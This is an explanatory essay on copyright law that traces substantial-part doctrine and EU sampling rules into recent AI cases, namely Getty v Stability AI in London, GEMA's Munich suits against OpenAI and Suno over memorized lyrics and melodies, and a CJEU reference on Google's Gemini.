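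The second question comes from the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, under which copying infringes if the defendant took the whole work or "any substantial part of it". The judge asks how important the copied features are to the plaintiff's work, considering quality more than quantity. Lord Millett saw no need to look at the defendant's design again at this stage. Differences between the designs may suggest that the defendant did not copy, but they do not excuse copying once it is proved. Learned Hand had made much the same point about MGM's film in 1936.

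Lord Hoffmann wrote, "Copyright law protects foxes better than hedgehogs", alluding to the old saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. He meant that copyright protects detail better than a simple idea. Anyone may use the idea of putting flowers on stripes, but copyright could protect the detailed way Ixia's designer had painted them.

In Britain, the rival artist who admitted working from a fairground poster could not defend herself by pointing to her goose. The judge would ask which features she took, such as the tent, the wheel and their positions, and whether together they were a substantial part of the first poster. She could still win if the arrangement was too commonplace to owe much to the first artist, but not by showing that her poster made a different impression.

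A defendant who admits copying may be better off on the question of substantiality than one who denies it and is disbelieved. When the only proof of copying is a long list of close similarities, the judge has already found the shared features numerous and detailed, and Lord Bingham thought that on the facts of *Designers Guild* this finding was almost bound to settle whether the part taken was substantial. A bare admission includes no such list, so the plaintiff still has to identify what the defendant took.

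Two writers of *The Holy Blood and the Holy Grail*, a speculative history about the descendants of Jesus, sued Dan Brown's publisher over *The Da Vinci Code*. Brown's wife had used their book for her research, and the name of one character, Leigh Teabing, combines one writer's surname with an anagram of the other's. In 2007 the Court of Appeal accepted that Brown had drawn on the book but ruled for the publisher, because the themes he took were too general to be a substantial part of their book. Cynthia Freeman had won for a similar reason in California after admitting that she used Irena Narell's history.

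### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

European Union law does not expressly require the copied part to be substantial. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives owners control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, held that eleven words from a newspaper article could be protected if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. It said that single words are not protected, because a writer creates by choosing, ordering and combining them.

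Sound recordings are different, since the right belongs to the producer who paid for the recording and does not depend on originality. In *Pelham* (2019), Moses Pelham had looped about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" under a rap song. The Court of Justice held that a recording's producer can prevent others from using even a very short sample. But if an artist changes the sample so much that it is "unrecognisable to the ear", the court held that the use is not a reproduction, because treating it as one would restrict artistic freedom too far.

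This rule falls between the two sides of the American split over sampling. Under *Bridgeport*, the undisputed use of a sample ended the inquiry, but under *Pelham* a court must still decide whether the sample is recognisable by ear. The Funkadelic guitar sample in *Bridgeport*, which the trial judge thought even fans would not recognise, might well have been lawful in Europe. But a recognisable sample infringes however little of the recording it takes, unless an exception such as quotation applies.

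In *Pelham*, the Court of Justice also held that a German rule went beyond the directive's closed list of exceptions. Section 24 of Germany's copyright act had let an author make "free use" of an earlier work to create a new, independent one. German courts applied it when the borrowed features had faded beside the originality of the new work. The German parliament repealed the section in 2021 and moved the idea into section 23, which requires permission to publish an adaptation. Under section 23, a new work that keeps a "sufficient distance" from the one it used does not count as an adaptation.

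Distance as a defence could excuse someone who had taken recognisable expression, but as part of the definition of adaptation it should excuse only someone whose work no longer shows that expression. The Court of Justice took a similar line in December 2025, in a case about furniture. It asked whether the creative elements of the earlier work were recognisable in the later one and held that the overall impression of the two was irrelevant, which is close to *Designers Guild*. The commuter who read "Night Feed" and went home to write about a tax inspector could admit it in any of these courts without risk.

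### Getty's case in London

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over the training of Stable Diffusion. Stability accepted that the training data included at least some of Getty's pictures. A similar admission helped greatly in the case against Anthropic, but it did little for Getty, which had no evidence that the model was trained in the United Kingdom. British copyright covers only acts done there, so Getty dropped its claim over training copies during the trial in June 2025. It also dropped a claim based on its rights in its picture database, and its claim over outputs after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

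The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who deal in infringing goods that somebody else may have made. The 1988 Act makes it unlawful to import or distribute an "article" that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article from abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this described Stable Diffusion, whether or not the finished model contained any of Getty's pictures, because training the model in Britain would have required copying them there.

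Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an article need not be a physical object, so a model that people download could be one. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and the model had never stored or reproduced Getty's pictures, although exposure to them in training had changed its weights. She contrasted the model with memory chips that, in an earlier case about PlayStation games, counted as infringing copies while they briefly held part of a game.

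Getty's reading is broad enough that it could cover the games Accolade's engineers made by copying whole Sega programs, even though the games contained almost none of Sega's code. If such copying would infringe under British law, the games would be infringing copies as soon as a shop imported them into Britain. The judge's reading, however, lets a developer copy millions of British photographs in another country and sell the resulting model in London. Parliament seems the right body to close that gap, because the words "infringing copy" are hard to apply to an object that contains no copy.

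The judge found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks in a few early pictures that carried Getty's watermark. She gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. Just before the 2026 hearing, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty would ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable. The appeal cannot settle whether training in Britain is lawful, or when a picture infringes, because Getty dropped those claims before judgment.

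### Nine song lyrics in Munich

A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over nine lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on them. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the text of each song, its author, its chorus and its first two verses. They put some of the questions to custom assistants built on GPT-4o, with web search turned off, so the assistants could not have looked up the lyrics online. The answers contained errors, but the lyrics were clearly recognisable.

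OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked these answers by testing prompts repeatedly and by telling the custom assistants that they were experts who knew every song lyric. To show how easily a user can steer a model, it offered a riddle of thirteen small tasks. One asked for another word for "without breath", one for six times six, and one for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. In order, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

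The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because its author had put the words into the prompt by breaking the lyrics into clues, whereas GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title. The judges also ruled out chance, given the length and complexity of the texts. They ran no control, such as asking the model for the lyrics of songs released after its training, but nobody could plausibly guess whole verses, and the errors in the answers do not weaken the case against chance much.

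OpenAI's undisputed use of the lyrics for training simplified the proof. LG München I reasoned that when the training data is known, a court can compare it with the model's responses to simple prompts. Otherwise, experts have to estimate from the model's statistics how probable each word was. But the court did not treat training alone as proof that the weights contained the lyrics; it also needed the outputs.

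The judges then had to decide whether memorized lyrics are a reproduction in law. German courts ask whether a work is fixed in a physical form that people can perceive, directly or with a device. OpenAI argued, much as it had to the U.S. Copyright Office, that its models hold only statistical relationships, and that the probabilities arise when a user types a question. The judges replied that the method of storage does not matter. They reasoned that an MP3 file is still a copy although it discards part of the music, and that some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. Nobody had to show where in the weights "Männer" was stored. It was enough that the model could generate words that recognisably reproduced it.

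German law allows copying for text and data mining, or automated analysis to find patterns, unless the owner has reserved the right. The judges accepted that this exception can cover the copies made to assemble training data. But they held that keeping whole lyrics in the model was unlawful because it was not preparation for analysis. They also found that the answers infringed and that OpenAI was responsible for them. A user can become responsible for an output by provoking it, but not by only asking for the words of a song.

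GEMA won an injunction, disclosure of OpenAI's revenue from the infringements, and a declaration that OpenAI owes damages. It lost a separate claim that ChatGPT had harmed the lyricists by attributing garbled versions to them. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still before the Munich Higher Regional Court when the same trial judges decided GEMA's next case.

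### One hundred and seventy-six attempts

On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely against Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls it the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can lead to liability in Germany. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reported that Suno did not dispute training its model on all six songs. Suno nevertheless denied copying them directly.

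This time GEMA sued over the music, not the lyrics. Its staff gave the generator the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt until a recognisable version came out. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that this took four attempts for one song, 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos".

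One could object that anyone who tries that many times will eventually get a match. The lyrics can also explain part of a match, because their syllables and stresses limit the rhythms that fit. A control would therefore have helped more here than in the OpenAI case. GEMA could have entered the lyrics of songs that Suno had never trained on, 176 times each, and counted how often the original tune appeared. The judges instead compared the music themselves, without appointing an expert, and examined bass figures and upbeats. They found, for example, that a listener would still hear the connection after a major sixth was replaced with a minor sixth. Several such details in one output are good evidence that the melody came from the model, though the evidence is stronger for the song that took four attempts than for the one that took 176.

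GEMA lost one of its claims because of the high request counts. Making a work available to the public means letting people access it at a time they choose, and the judges doubted that this described a song that might need 176 requests. They instead held Suno liable under a broader right of communication to the public.

Because the training took place in the United States, the judges applied American law to it and rejected fair use on all four factors. They distinguished the rulings for Anthropic and Meta because Suno's outputs did reproduce the works. According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), the actual similarity between outputs and originals matters to these judges, not how transformative a training method is in the abstract. Judge Chhabria's dilution theory does not depend on any such similarity. The Munich court's reading of fair use does not bind American courts, and its judgment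 was open to appeal.

### Why London and Munich disagreed about weights

*German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, September 2026) described the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the English one. Much of the difference comes from the evidence. Getty did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion had kept any particular photograph, and its main argument was designed to make that unnecessary. GEMA's whole case was that particular songs appeared in the output. Since memorization varies so much from work to work, it can be true both that Stable Diffusion does not contain Getty's pictures and that GPT-4o contains "Männer". If Getty had used Stable Diffusion to generate a near-copy of one of its own photographs, as researchers have done with the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, Smith would have faced a much harder question.

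The courts also applied different rules. Smith had to decide whether an imported model was an "infringing copy", and Getty's argument was about how Stability had made it. The Munich court had to decide whether OpenAI and Suno were themselves reproducing songs on servers in Germany, so where the models were trained did not matter to that part of the claim.

The British and German definitions of a copy are much closer than the results of the cases. Under the British Act, copying includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means. The German definition depends on whether a device can make the work perceptible. Both countries' laws had to comply with the same 2001 directive while Britain was in the EU. GEMA's evidence could therefore support a claim in London too, if a British judge accepted that a model stores whatever a user can reliably get out of it.

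The two courts do differ in principle on this point. Smith treated the weights as the product of learning from pictures, while the Munich judges asked what a model's weights allow a machine to reconstruct. According to Pinsent Masons, critics of the Munich approach say that a model holds information only in tiny pieces and assembles them for a particular prompt. But a compressed file also holds information in pieces that software has to reassemble. The criticism is stronger when the prompt supplies much of the work, and the Munich judges partly allowed for that by relying on simple prompts. Their test seems better for a song that a model reproduces when a user types its title.

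Jurisdiction also affected the outcomes. Stability and Suno had both used their plaintiffs' works, but outside the countries where they were sued. GEMA could add the American training to its Munich case because German law lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before the same court. English courts can also hear claims under foreign copyright law, as Britain's Supreme Court held in 2011 in a dispute over *Star Wars* stormtrooper helmets, but Getty chose to bring its American claim in the United States.

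### A Hungarian publisher and Gemini

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generative AI. In its first case on the subject, *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian operator of news websites complained that between June 2023 and May 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini gave answers partly identical to its articles. The operator relies on the right EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications. That right does not cover single words or very short extracts, so here too the amount taken matters. The Hungarian court also asked whether training a model on such articles is a reproduction and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining permits it.

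Google admitted very little. When a judge asked at the hearing whether it acknowledged a risk that its models memorize text, its lawyer replied that this could not be ruled out completely in a statistical system, but that there was no evidence of it in this case, Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reported. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* had already called the reference "factually murky".

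Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general advising the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he recommends that the Court decline to answer the training questions, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles. Despite the same lack of an admission, he considered Gemini's answers and thought it had presumably used the articles for them, since it searches the web and fetches pages before it replies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports his conclusion that retrieving and reusing press articles in this way can infringe in some circumstances. He treated the copies made while fetching an article separately from the answer that Gemini shows the user.

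Szpunar discussed training anyway, while warning that some of his views on it were provisional. He thinks training involves reproducing the works, and he sees no conflict between the mining exception and the normal ways owners exploit them. His opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled when he delivered it. If the Court follows him and leaves the training questions unanswered, it will not decide whether a model's weights can be a reproduction. The Munich judges refused Suno's request to refer its case to Luxembourg, but the appeal courts hearing GEMA's cases could still refer questions there.
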